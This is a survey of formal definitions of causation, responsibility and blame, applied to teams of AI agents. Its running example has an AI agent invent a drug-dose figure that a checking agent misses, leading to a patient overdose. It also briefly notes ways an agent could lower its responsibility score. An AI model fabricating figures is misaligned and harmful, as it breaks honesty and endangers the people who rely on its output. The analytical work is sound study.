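# Formal Definitions of Responsibility and Blame Among Interacting AI Agents

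## Causes, agents and outcomes

A formal definition of responsibility is a mathematical rule for working out which agents are responsible for an outcome, usually a harm, and in some versions how responsible each one is. Its inputs are what each agent did, what it could have done instead, what it knew, and how the agents' actions combined. Philosophers and legal scholars have argued over such rules for centuries, mostly with people in mind. Computer scientists began to write them as equations around 2000, and this work has a new use now that companies run teams of AI agents, which are programs that plan, use other software and hand work to one another. There are several rival definitions, and they often give different answers for the same case.

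Suppose a clinic has three such agents prepare a guide to drug doses. The first collects the doses and invents a figure for one drug when it can't find one. The second writes the figure into the guide. The third is supposed to check every figure against its source, but it lets this one through. A nurse follows the guide and a patient gets an overdose. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for methods that trace failures in teams of language-model agents, attributes this kind of failure to the checking agent, because the team could still have recovered until that agent missed the error. That answer is defensible, but someone could also point to the first agent, which made the figure up, or to the clinic, which gave the guide to a nurse. That person need not be wrong about the facts and may be asking a different question.

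### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

The narrowest question about the clinic is whose actions caused the overdose. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents across organisations, reserves the word "attribution" for assigning causal responsibility to the agents and to the people or firms they act for. Attribution takes little more than good records when there is only one agent, but when there are several, someone may have to reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards. Some outcomes have no single point of failure, because they come from behaviour that no agent shows in isolation.

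An agent can cause an outcome without being responsible for it. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gives the examples of a train driver whose train hits a car crossing the line illegally and a hotel guest who turns on a light and sets off a short circuit. Both caused something bad, but neither could have known. On his account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting otherwise. Control is a notoriously difficult concept when applied to people, but for software he counts any action that results from the correct running of a program as under the program's control. He sets aside role responsibility, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on the ship, because it need not involve causing anything.

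Blame requires more than responsibility. For Beckers, it also depends on how bad the outcome was, whether the alternative would have been worse, and what the agent gave up by choosing as it did. Authors define these terms differently, so the same word can refer to different things in two papers. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern consider a doctor whose treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor did not know about the side effect, he may be fully responsible for the death in their sense and still not be to blame, though they add that a court may care less about what he knew than about what he should have known. Beckers would probably not call that doctor responsible at all, since he makes knowledge a part of responsibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define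 moral responsibility by combining causation, blameworthiness and intention. Other papers avoid defining moral responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, offers its definition as at most a contribution towards a moral one.

Legal liability can differ from all of these. Corporate law holds the firm, rather than its individual employees, liable as a single legal entity. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes similar structures for collectives of AI agents, because there may be no single agent that is fully responsible for what the collective does. The clinic might have to compensate the patient even if no person or program deserved blame.

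### Causal models

Most of the formal definitions need some account of causing, and the usual tool for it is the causal model, in the form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it in the 1990s. A model begins with variables. For the dose guide three will do: F is 1 if the first agent invents a figure and 0 if it does not, P is 1 if the checking agent passes the guide without catching the error, and H is 1 if the patient comes to harm. Next come equations, one for each variable that the model is meant to explain. Here the important one is

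H = F and P

so that harm follows only if both things go wrong. Whatever determines F and P in turn (the agents' instructions, a gap in the source) stays outside the model as background. One complete setting of the background factors is a context, and as long as the equations contain no loops, a context settles the value of every variable. In the context of the story F = 1 and P = 1, and therefore H = 1.

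An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. To find out what would have happened if the checking agent had caught the error, we replace the equation for P with P = 0, leave the other equations unchanged and recompute, which gives H = 0. The equals sign works in only one direction, like an assignment in a programming language. If a pharmacist corrects the dose, that sets H to 0 but leaves F at 1, because stopping the harm does not undo the invention.

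Whoever writes the model partly settles what counts as a cause by choosing its variables. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, notes that in a model with no variable for smoking, smoking cannot be a cause of anyone's lung cancer. The model above has no variable for the second agent, which copied the figure into the guide, so that agent cannot be a cause of the overdose under any definition. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, regard this dependence on the model as a strength because it turns a dispute about causes into one about which model better represents the facts, and they point out that lawyers argue about this all the time.

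### The but-for test and its two failures

The oldest definition of a cause in a particular episode is the but-for test, which goes back at least to Hume. An action is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and replacing the action with some other one, by intervention, would have prevented the outcome. Halpern calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, which concern civil wrongs. Under this test, both agents in the clinic model are causes of the overdose, since either could have prevented it by acting differently. To single out the checking agent, the benchmark's rule must also use the time at which recovery became impossible.

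The test breaks down when an outcome has causes to spare. In an example that Beckers takes from earlier work, two assassins fire at the same victim and both bullets pierce the heart at exactly the same moment. Write A₁ and A₂ for the two shots and V for the victim's death:

V = A₁ or A₂

If either A₁ or A₂ alone is set to 0, V is still 1 because the other shot is enough to kill the man. In this situation, called overdetermination, neither shot is a but-for cause of his death, even though he died of gunshot wounds.

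Preemption is harder to handle. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so by the but-for test her throw was not a cause. Yet almost everyone thinks her throw was a cause and Billy's was not. The same problem arises in court when two fires advance on a house and one burns it down before the other gets there. According to Halpern and Pearl, many juries would consider the first fire the actual cause.

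### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl published their first definition of an actual cause in 2001. They keep the idea of dependence but allow it to be tested under a contingency, with some of the other variables set to values they did not actually have. If the second assassin had not fired, the victim's death would have depended on the first assassin's shot. The first shot is therefore a cause, and by the same argument so is the second.

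Applied without limits, the idea would also make Billy's throw a cause: suppose that Suzy does not throw, and the bottle's fate depends on him. Part of the trouble lies in the model. If the only variables are Suzy's throw (ST), Billy's throw (BT) and the bottle shattering (BS), with BS = ST or BT, then the equations have the same form as those for the assassins and no definition based on them could separate the two stories. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle (SH) and Billy's rock hitting it (BH):

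- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

They then limit which contingencies are allowed. They divide the variables into those on the path from the candidate cause to the outcome and those off it. Under some setting of the off-path variables, changing the candidate cause must remove the outcome. Under the same setting, if the candidate cause is unchanged, the outcome must still occur, even when any of the on-path variables are returned to their actual values. Finally, the cause must contain nothing superfluous, so the combination of throwing a rock and sneezing does not count as a cause.

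Suzy's throw counts as a cause. With BT set to 0, the bottle shatters if she throws and stays whole if she does not. Billy's throw does not count, even though the bottle depends on it in the same way when only ST is set to 0. His rock never hit the bottle, so the actual value of BH is 0. If BH is reset to 0 while Billy throws and Suzy does not, the bottle survives despite his throw.

The limit turned out to be too loose. In a counterexample by Hopkins and Pearl, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead. The 2001 definition counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death, because it allows the contingency in which B shoots and C does not. Halpern and Pearl tightened the condition in 2005, but further counterexamples followed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) replaced it with a simpler rule that lets the test hold other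 variables fixed only at their actual values. Suzy's throw passes this test because, with BH held at 0 (Billy's rock did miss), setting ST to 0 leaves the bottle whole. Billy's throw fails whichever variables are held fixed, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws.

Under this modified definition, the first shot alone is no longer a cause, because the test can hold A₂ only at its actual value of 1. The two shots together are a cause, since removing both saves the victim, and each shot is part of that cause. Halpern sees it as an advantage that the modified definition distinguishes a harm that needed both actions from a harm for which either was enough. Under the original definition, each action is a cause in both cases. He concedes that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

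The modified definition still has trouble with Beckers's variant of the gun-loading story, in which C shoots only if B does not. A's loading still contributed nothing to the death, yet it becomes part of a cause, because unloading the gun and having B pull the trigger would together have kept the prisoner alive. Omissions raise a different problem, which is relevant to any large team of agents. In Halpern's example, a hospital has a hundred doctors, and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him. Any of the other ninety-nine could have treated him, so each of their omissions is a cause of his staying ill, even by the plain but-for test. Halpern's remedy is to rank situations by how normal they are and ignore alternatives that are less normal than what happened. It is less normal for a doctor to treat someone else's patient than for the assigned doctor to forget, so the other ninety-nine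 omissions no longer count as causes. This solves the problem, but it makes the definition of a cause depend on expectations about who should do what.

### The NESS test

The second repair comes from the legal scholar Richard Wright, who built on the work of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. He proposed that a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). This means that some set of conditions, all of which actually held, was sufficient for the outcome with the candidate in it and insufficient without it. The candidate has to be necessary only to that set, even if the outcome might have come about in some other way. The first assassin's shot is sufficient for the death by itself, and removing it leaves nothing in the set, so it is a NESS cause. The same reasoning applies to the second shot, so each is a cause in its own right, as under Halpern and Pearl's original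 definition.

In cases of preemption, the verdict depends on what counts as "sufficient". In Wright's example, Paula poisons Victoria's tea, Victoria drinks it, and Sharon shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Wright answers that the poison would be a cause only if Victoria had been alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that the poisoning and the drinking are sufficient for her death without that condition, because if Victoria was not alive when the poison took effect, she was already dead. Once one starts adding conditions, such as that she had no immunity or that nobody gave her an antidote, it is hard to see where to stop.

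Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, answers the objection by reading the equations of a causal model as causal laws. A set of conditions is sufficient for an outcome if it fixes the outcome's value regardless of the other variables' values, and one event is a NESS cause of another if a chain of such direct links connects them. Suzy's throw leads to her rock hitting the bottle, which leads to the bottle shattering. A chain from Billy's throw would have to include his rock hitting the bottle, which did not happen. The same analysis resolves the poisoned tea case once the model has a variable for the poison taking effect.

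These chains can also make Suzy a NESS cause of the broken bottle when she does nothing. Suppose she holds on to her rock and Billy breaks the bottle with his. Her not throwing leads to her rock not hitting the bottle. That, together with Billy's throw, leads to his rock hitting it, which leads to the shattering. Beckers calls this result unacceptable and adds a condition about what would have happened otherwise. His counterfactual NESS definition is discussed later, with the accounts of blameworthiness.

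### Acting together

A joint action consists of one action by each agent. Each of the two assassins can shoot or hold fire, so there are four joint actions, and the victim survives only if both hold fire. A coalition is any subset of the agents, treated as able to act together. Neither assassin could have saved the victim by holding fire alone, but the coalition of both could have.

A strategy specifies what an agent will do in every situation it can tell apart from others. Billy's might be to throw regardless, or to throw only if he sees that Suzy has not. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, criticize the rock-throwing equations because they do not specify the children's strategies or whether either child knew about the other. They instead model the episode as a game, a tree of possible moves that records which positions a player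 cannot distinguish. This lets them separate forward from backward responsibility. Forward responsibility concerns the whole game before anyone moves, and belongs to those with the power to rule out the outcome. Backward responsibility concerns a single course of events that ended in the outcome. In its causal form, a coalition has backward responsibility if it could have avoided the outcome by following a different strategy while everyone else kept to theirs, which is the but-for test applied to groups.

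This approach makes Suzy and Billy equally responsible, and Baier and colleagues defend that result. They replace the children with two assassins who fire without knowing of each other, where only physics determines whose bullet arrives first, and argue that we would hold both responsible, morally or legally. Beckers considers nearly the same case and disagrees, arguing that the slower assassin did not cause the death and so is not responsible for it, though his act of shooting is still blameworthy. Both sides can accept that only the first bullet killed, but they disagree about whether an agent must be an actual cause of an outcome to be responsible for it.

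## Responsibility as causal contribution

Chockler and Halpern agree with Beckers that an agent has no responsibility for an outcome it did not cause. In 2004, they added a way to grade the agents that did cause it. Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, every voter is a cause when a candidate wins an election 11–0, and each of the six supporters is a cause when the candidate wins 6–5. However, one supporter switching sides would have reversed the 6–5 result but not the 11–0 result, and Chockler and Halpern wanted a score that reflects this difference.

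### Counting changes

They call the score the degree of responsibility and define it as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. The changes must respect Halpern and Pearl's limits on contingencies. An action that is not a cause scores 0. A but-for cause needs no changes, so it scores 1.

Each voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, because five others must switch sides, making the count 6–5, before her vote decides the result (k = 5). If only four others switch, the count is 7–4, and her own switch would narrow it to 6–5 without changing the winner. At 1001–0, five hundred others would have to switch, so the degree falls to 1/501. At 6–5, each winning voter has a degree of 1 and each losing voter 0. The two assassins who fire at the same moment each have a degree of 1/2. In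 the dose-guide model, the first agent and the checking agent each have a degree of 1 because both are but-for causes.

Suzy's score depends on how one models the rock-throwing. In the simple model, where the bottle shatters if either child throws, her throw becomes decisive only if Billy does not throw. That is one change, so she scores 1/2, as does Billy. In the model with variables for whose rock hits, one can leave Billy's throw as it was and hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of 0. The bottle then depends on Suzy's throw without any change to what actually happened, so k = 0 and she scores 1. But this contingency requires a case in which Suzy does not throw and Billy throws but misses, even though the example assumes he never misses. If one rules out such cases, Suzy's throw is again decisive only if Billy does not throw, and her score returns to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern give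 the figure as 1/2 in their introduction and as 1 in their worked example, and the journal version keeps both. The two figures are consistent only if the introduction tacitly excludes cases in which Billy throws and misses.

A later version of the score removes the discrepancy. In *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) use Halpern's modified definition of a cause, under which a contingency can only hold variables at their actual values. The degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is the smallest possible total of variables in the cause and variables held fixed. In the simple model, the cause is the pair of throws, so k = 2. In the detailed model, the cause is Suzy's throw alone, but one other variable has to stay fixed, so k is again 2 and her degree is 1/2 in both models. The degrees in the elections do not change. In the 11–0 win, any six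 of the eleven voters together form a cause, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

### Blame as expected responsibility

Computing these scores requires knowing exactly what happened and how the world works. The agent usually lacked this knowledge when it acted, so Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame. It depends on the agent's epistemic state, which is the set of situations the agent considered possible before acting, with a probability for each. Each situation consists of a causal model and a context. The degree of blame is the average of the action's degree of responsibility in each situation, weighted by probability.

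Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds a live bullet and the other nine hold blanks, and none of the men knows who has the bullet. The man who has it bears degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others bear 0. If each man thinks the ten possibilities equally likely, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who has the bullet but is certain that he has a blank has responsibility 1 and blame 0, and these scores are reversed for one who has a blank but is certain that he has the bullet.

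For Suzy the sum is a little longer. Before she throws, she thinks four situations equally likely, and her throw would have a different role in each:

- Billy has already broken the bottle, so her degree of responsibility is 0.
- Billy throws extra hard and the two rocks land together, which gives 1/2.
- Billy throws normally and her rock lands first, which gives 1 in the detailed model.
- Billy does not throw, which gives 1.

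The average is 5/8. If one excludes the world in which Billy inexplicably misses, her score when her rock lands first drops to 1/2, which lowers her degree of blame to 1/2 as well.

The formula leaves open whose probabilities to use, and at what time. The doctor who did not know about his drug's side effect has a degree of blame of 0 relative to what he believed, but a high one relative to what he would have believed if he had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. After the patient's death, the doctor will probably think it likely that the drug was the cause, which gives a third value. According to Hart and Honoré, different legal theories have treated each of these epistemic states as relevant.

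The cost attributed to the same conduct can depend on whether it is calculated before or after the outcome is known. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from the statistician Glenn Shafer, a farmer sprays insecticide, which raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so the spraying has an expected cost of $30 before anyone falls ill. If the neighbour does catch a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is 1/3, because two of every three people who would catch a cold after the spraying would have caught it anyway. The farmer's degree of blame is then 1/3, and the corresponding damage is $100.

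### What the score measures

The best argument for the degree of responsibility is that it measures something definite, namely how far the actual situation was from one in which the action would have made the difference. Every actual cause gets a positive score, so an agent can't escape responsibility by pointing out that someone else would have done the same damage. The measure also separates what an agent did from what it knew, so people who disagree about one can still agree about the other. Engineers can use it to find single points of failure, which are the components with degree 1. If any one of three states is enough for a system to meet its specification, each state has degree 1/3, and the system can lose any two and still work. *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book of that name for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, observes that the underlying definition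 of cause works well for machinery but can clash with intuition in law and everyday life, where people's judgements shift with the way someone describes the events.

Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and much of the criticism of the score comes from expecting it to measure something else. The degrees need not add up to 1, so they aren't shares of responsibility. In the 11–0 election the eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6, and in the 6–5 election the six majority voters' degrees add up to 6. When Suzy's rock arrives first, her score is 1/2 and Billy's is 0, so half of the responsibility for the broken bottle seems to belong to nobody. Dividing a $100 bill for the bottle therefore requires a different kind of rule.

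The score also shrinks when more agents misbehave. Alechina and colleagues consider a plan that succeeds only if all n tasks get done. An agent that alone neglects its task has degree 1, but if all n agents neglect theirs, each has degree 1/n. They think this is right because each omission seems less of a cause when there are many. American tort law often works the opposite way. Chockler and Halpern cite the principle that a defendant's responsibility does not decrease because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, the bottle's owner could recover the whole $100 from Suzy if Billy had no money. This is a practical worry for a team of AI agents, because an agent that skips its work gets a lower score if its colleagues skip theirs.

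The score also doesn't measure how much an agent contributed. A lone voter who elects a candidate 1–0 has degree 1, and so does each of the hundred who elect one 100–99, although any of the hundred could reasonably say that he was not the only one. Chockler and Halpern try to account for size with an example in which one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch, which can bear 999, collapses. They give each person 1/2 and propose weighting the variables so that the heavier load counts for more. But under their own definition each person has degree 1, because either could have saved the porch by staying away, which makes each load a but-for cause. The weighted formula also gives both people 1, because there are no other changes to weigh. The weights would make a difference if the porch could bear only 99 pounds. Either load would then have been enough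 to collapse it, and the weights would change the scores from 1/2 each to 0.9 for the heavier load and 0.1 for the lighter one.

Motives and alternatives play no part in either score. Chockler and Halpern say that Truman was, in their sense, partly responsible and partly to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that this does not settle whether he acted wrongly, which depends on his alternatives and their consequences. The degree of blame does depend on what the agent believed. A child who pulls a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father has responsibility 1, but probably blame 0, because he did not think that anyone could die. The degree of blame ignores what an agent would have had to give up to act otherwise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later proposed a degree of blameworthiness that uses a utility function to account for this.

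The hardest objection to answer is that the degree of responsibility depends on how the modeller chooses variables. The degree of 1/6 in the 11–0 election assumes one variable per voter. If a modeller instead gives one variable to the first voter and a single variable to the other ten, recording how all ten voted, then changing that second variable once can move five votes. So k = 1 and the first voter's degree rises to 1/2, although the votes and the counting rule are the same. Chockler and Halpern reply that suitable weights would repair this case and that modellers need to be careful. That is fair for an election, where one variable per voter is the obvious choice. It is less reassuring for a software agent, because a modeller could treat a whole run, each message, or each tool call as a single action, and the score would depend on that decision.

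### The cost of computing it

Finding k means searching through combinations of other variables, and n variables have 2ⁿ subsets. Chockler and Halpern prove that in general the problem is complete for the class FP^(Σ₂ᵖ[log n]). Roughly, an efficient program could compute the degree of responsibility by calling a subroutine for problems one level harder than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. It would need only about log n calls, because each call can halve the range of possible values. When every variable has just two values, a subroutine for NP is enough, as *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* shows. Computing the degree of blame requires the same work for every situation in the epistemic state. No known algorithm computes either degree in polynomial time for all models.

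Responsibility is easier to compute in some kinds of model. Alechina and colleagues translate team plans into causal models and find that the equations never need negation, because doing a task can only help later tasks. In such models one can identify a cause in polynomial time, though computing the degree of responsibility is still NP-complete. If each later task can also be enabled by only one combination of earlier tasks, both problems take polynomial time. Redundancy therefore makes the score hard to compute, and it is also why the score is needed, since a simple but-for test fails when there is redundancy. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), which studies computer-controlled machinery, uses a version of the score that divides 1 by the size of a minimal set of variables necessary for the failure. It also treats exact calculation as intractable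 and approximates the score by sampling random events.

### Agents that act more than once

Voters and rock-throwers each make a single move, but AI agents usually make many, and each agent sees only part of what is going on. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends the account to this setting. The process in the title is a standard model of a team. At every step, each agent receives a partial observation, updates its information state (whatever it bases its decisions on) and chooses an action by a policy that may be random. Chance and the agents' joint action then determine the next state.

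To turn such a process into a causal model, Triantafyllou and colleagues replace every random event with a fixed equation and a noise variable, as though all the dice had been rolled in advance. The noise values are the context, and they determine the entire run. To find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently at step 3, one changes that action, keeps the same noise values and replays the rest. Many causal models fit the same observed probabilities but give different results for the replay. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore choose a class of models in which the replay can switch to a different result only if the change made that result relatively more likely. This rules out one sort of implausible answer, but the choice is still an assumption that affects the scores.

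They then argue that Halpern's modified definition goes wrong when agents react to one another. Suppose a bodyguard suspects a poisoning and puts an antidote into the victim's water. The assassin sees this, poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. If the assassin's action is held fixed, the victim would have lived had the bodyguard put the antidote into the wine, so the modified definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink was unprotected, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim by choosing the other glass. Halpern's usual remedy, ranking situations by normality, does not help here because it removes every cause, including the poisoning.

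Their own definition starts from a smallest set of actions whose joint change would have prevented the outcome. An action in that set is part of the cause if its agent would have been in the same information state in the replay, where those actions are changed, as in reality. If the agent's information would have been different, the action is only a contingency. In the bodyguard case, changing the assassin's choice of the wine would have been enough by itself, because the antidote would have neutralized poison in the water. The bodyguard's choice is therefore never in a smallest set.

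Another of their examples shows how an agent could manipulate its score. An assassin poisons a glass of water and plans to check it later and poison it then if it is still clean. The first attempt succeeds, so he does nothing later. Saving the victim requires undoing the poisoning and also holding the assassin to his later inaction. That makes two actions, only one of which belongs to the cause, so his degree of responsibility is 1/2 with the denominator that Alechina and colleagues use. Without the backup plan, it would have been 1. The loophole arises because this denominator counts the variables held fixed, the same change that gave Suzy a stable score. Under the 2004 rule, which counts only variables that change, he scores 1 with or without a backup.

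Triantafyllou and colleagues close the loophole by leaving an agent's own contingency actions out of the denominator. The earlier scores also depend only on the cause that gives an agent its highest score, so they don't reflect how many ways the agent had to prevent the outcome. The new family of scores averages over all the causes, with weights that the user chooses. The user can give equal weight to every cause, every alternative action, or every contingency, or weight each by how much better the result would have been.

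The researchers tested the definitions on a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes and the team with the higher combined bid takes each prize. Two agents with simple, fixed strategies played against two opponents, and the analysis covered 250 games of four to eight rounds that the agents did not win. In one five-round game, everybody matched the prize card every time, for a 0–0 draw, and the search still found 19 combinations of cause, alternative action and contingency. As the responsibility score included more of these combinations, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to its partner, which had more alternatives in the opening round.

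In six-round games the agents took 12 actions in total. In at least half of these games, two or more of the actions qualified as parts of causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition but were contingencies by the researchers' own new standard. Under the but-for test, this was true of three or more actions in at least half of the games. The largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility from correcting such errors in any game was 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring rule. But removing causes that were larger than necessary changed the Chockler–Halpern score in only one of the 250 games. More generally, two reasonable definitions of a cause can lead to very different scores for the same game, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

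### Searching for causes

The 2022 experiments relied on exhaustive search, which soon becomes impossible. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, replace it with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs. The algorithm builds a set of interventions, choosing for each one a time step, then an agent, then an action that the agent could have taken instead. After each intervention, it can either test whether the outcome changes or add another. Once it finds a set that changes the outcome, it discards all larger sets that contain it, since they cannot be minimal. It mostly searches branches that have produced high scores or brought the team closer to winning.

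The researchers tested the algorithm on Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades, running it ten times on each of 50 lost or drawn games per hand size. In ten-card Euchre it found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, whereas exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion. For ten-card Spades the figures were 350,000 and 6.2 billion. The algorithm always reached the target except in thirteen-card Goofspiel, where it did so in 96% of runs. To keep the causes readable, the researchers considered only sets of up to four interventions.

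All this assumes that the algorithm has the noise values, the random draws of the actual game. An investigator often has only the record of what happened and must infer those values from it. For that case, the researchers drew ten plausible sets of noise values for each game and averaged the results. In the largest games they tested this way, the estimated degrees were within 0.25 of the true ones in more than 75% of runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of that size could easily reverse the order of two agents. More computing would not remove the error, because in many games the record did not contain enough information to determine what would have happened otherwise.

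### Effects that pass through other agents

An action can matter mainly because of how others respond to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulated hospital in which an AI recommends one of eight treatments for a patient with sepsis and a simulated clinician may override it. If the treatment fails and a different recommendation would have saved the patient, the other treatment may have been better, or recommending it may only have prompted the clinician to step in. To separate these possibilities, the paper keeps the AI's actions as they were but has the clinician act as he would have if the AI had recommended the alternative. The resulting change in the patient's chances is the part of the effect that comes from the clinician's response.

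The part of the effect that came through the clinician was often large. The researchers selected alternative AI actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Even when the clinician's trust in the AI was fairly high (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), close to 40% of these actions had an effect of more than 75 points through the clinician alone. This effect fell to zero when the clinician trusted the AI completely and never intervened. A but-for test would attribute the whole difference to the AI in every one of these cases.

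In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) go on to divide the full effect of a single action into parts. In one simulated case, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. They trace 54.4% of that effect to the patient's condition and 45.6% to what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards. They divide the second share between the two using the Shapley value, which is each agent's average marginal contribution. They suggest that a clinician who has never worked with this version of the AI can't be expected to predict its responses. If the AI's portion is excluded for that reason, he would bear 73.5% of the blame for his action. The method therefore takes account of the agent's knowledge, as the degree of blame does, but treats what the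 agent could foresee about the patient separately from what it could foresee about its partner. As in the card games, the numbers depend on an assumption about how chance enters the model.

The same paper reports a result that is awkward for teams of AI agents. A language model acts as planner and tells two other agents which objects to pick up and where to deliver them. When the researchers force one of these agents to pick up a different object, the planner changes its instructions and the agent delivers the object somewhere else. The method gives the planner a score of zero and attributes all of the effect that passes through agents' behaviour to the disobedient agent. This happens because the method fixes what every other agent does before measuring what the planner's actions add, and a planner that can only give instructions then cannot affect the outcome.

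## Blameworthiness as what the agent believed and could have done

Every score in the previous section is based on causation. Even Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which depends on an agent's beliefs, is an average of a causal score over the situations the agent thought possible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave causation out of the calculation. Their degree of blameworthiness measures how much the agent believed its action raised the probability of the outcome compared with an alternative action, and it is reduced if the alternative would have been more burdensome for the agent.

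### The formula and its cost term

Let a be the action the agent chose and a′ an alternative. The agent's epistemic state gives the outcome a probability under each action, and the formula begins with the difference:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))

If the alternative would have made the outcome more likely, δ is 0. The rest of the formula is the discount. Every action has a cost c to the agent, in units of utility, and N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

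δ × (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N

and the degree of blameworthiness of a is the highest value that any alternative gives. An alternative that costs no more than a brings no discount.

Suppose the checking agent at the clinic has three options. It believes that passing the guide unread costs nothing and carries a 30% chance of harm. A spot check would cut the chance to 10% at a cost of 1, and checking every figure would cut it to 5% at a cost of 4. The agent passes the guide unread. For the spot check δ is 0.20 and for the full check it is 0.25, but the final score also depends on N:

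| N | Relative to the spot check | Relative to the full check | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.198 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Whoever applies the definition picks N, and a larger N makes the cost matter less. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the discount somewhat subjective and expect N to vary with the situation. In this example, N also changes what the agent should have done instead. When N is 5 or 10, the score comes from skipping the spot check, and when N is 100, it comes from skipping the full check. The modeller also decides which variables count as costs, such as effort, time, danger or emotional upheaval. A company that assigns a high cost to its agents' time could therefore excuse them from thorough work without changing anyone's beliefs about the risk.

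The discount is for cases like Bob's. He could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, so he did nothing and Tom died. The difference in probability is 1, the highest possible, but few people would blame Bob. If N is only slightly larger than the cost of Bob's life, his score is close to 0.

Blameworthiness always relates to a particular outcome. Suppose six people die if an agent does not pull a lever. If it does, five still die, but the sixth has only a 20% chance of being killed. An agent that does not pull the lever has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, ignoring costs, 0.8 for the sixth. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to a prosecutor deciding which charges to bring.

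The formula doesn't depend on what happens after the agent acts. If a pharmacist corrects the dose and the patient is fine, the checking agent's score stays the same. This makes the score easy to compute, in time polynomial in the number of situations the agent considers possible and the number of actions it has. It also gives "blameworthy" an unusual meaning. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one is fully blameworthy for that one death, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that others might prefer to call him responsible instead.

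Intention needs a separate definition. Roughly, an agent intended to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its action once that outcome was already settled. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus for an inheritance while Sibella is having lunch with Rufus. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were, so he intends only Rufus's death. The full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if already settled, would remove the agent's reason to act. It also requires that the intended result be the best one the agent thought possible, so a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation did not intend the death. The modeller has to choose a reference set of alternative actions for the comparison, which *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) identifies as an important difference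 from Kleiman-Weiner's earlier work. The result also depends on the choice of variables. If the trolley must hit a man in order to stop, the person who diverts it intends to hit him but not to kill him, unless the model uses one variable for both events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not combine intention, blameworthiness and causation into one score, because they think it is unclear how to do so.

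### Avoiding the outcome or avoiding causing it

An agent that is certain the harm will happen anyway has a degree of blameworthiness of 0, because no alternative lowers the probability of the harm. If each of two assassins is certain that the other will shoot, both score 0, whereas Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame gives each 1/2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result. In their example, Jones votes for Smith in an election, and the army will install Smith if he loses. They find it reasonable that Jones is not blameworthy for Smith's taking office if the army is sure to succeed. They add that nobody could really be certain the army would succeed, and that any doubt gives Jones a positive score.

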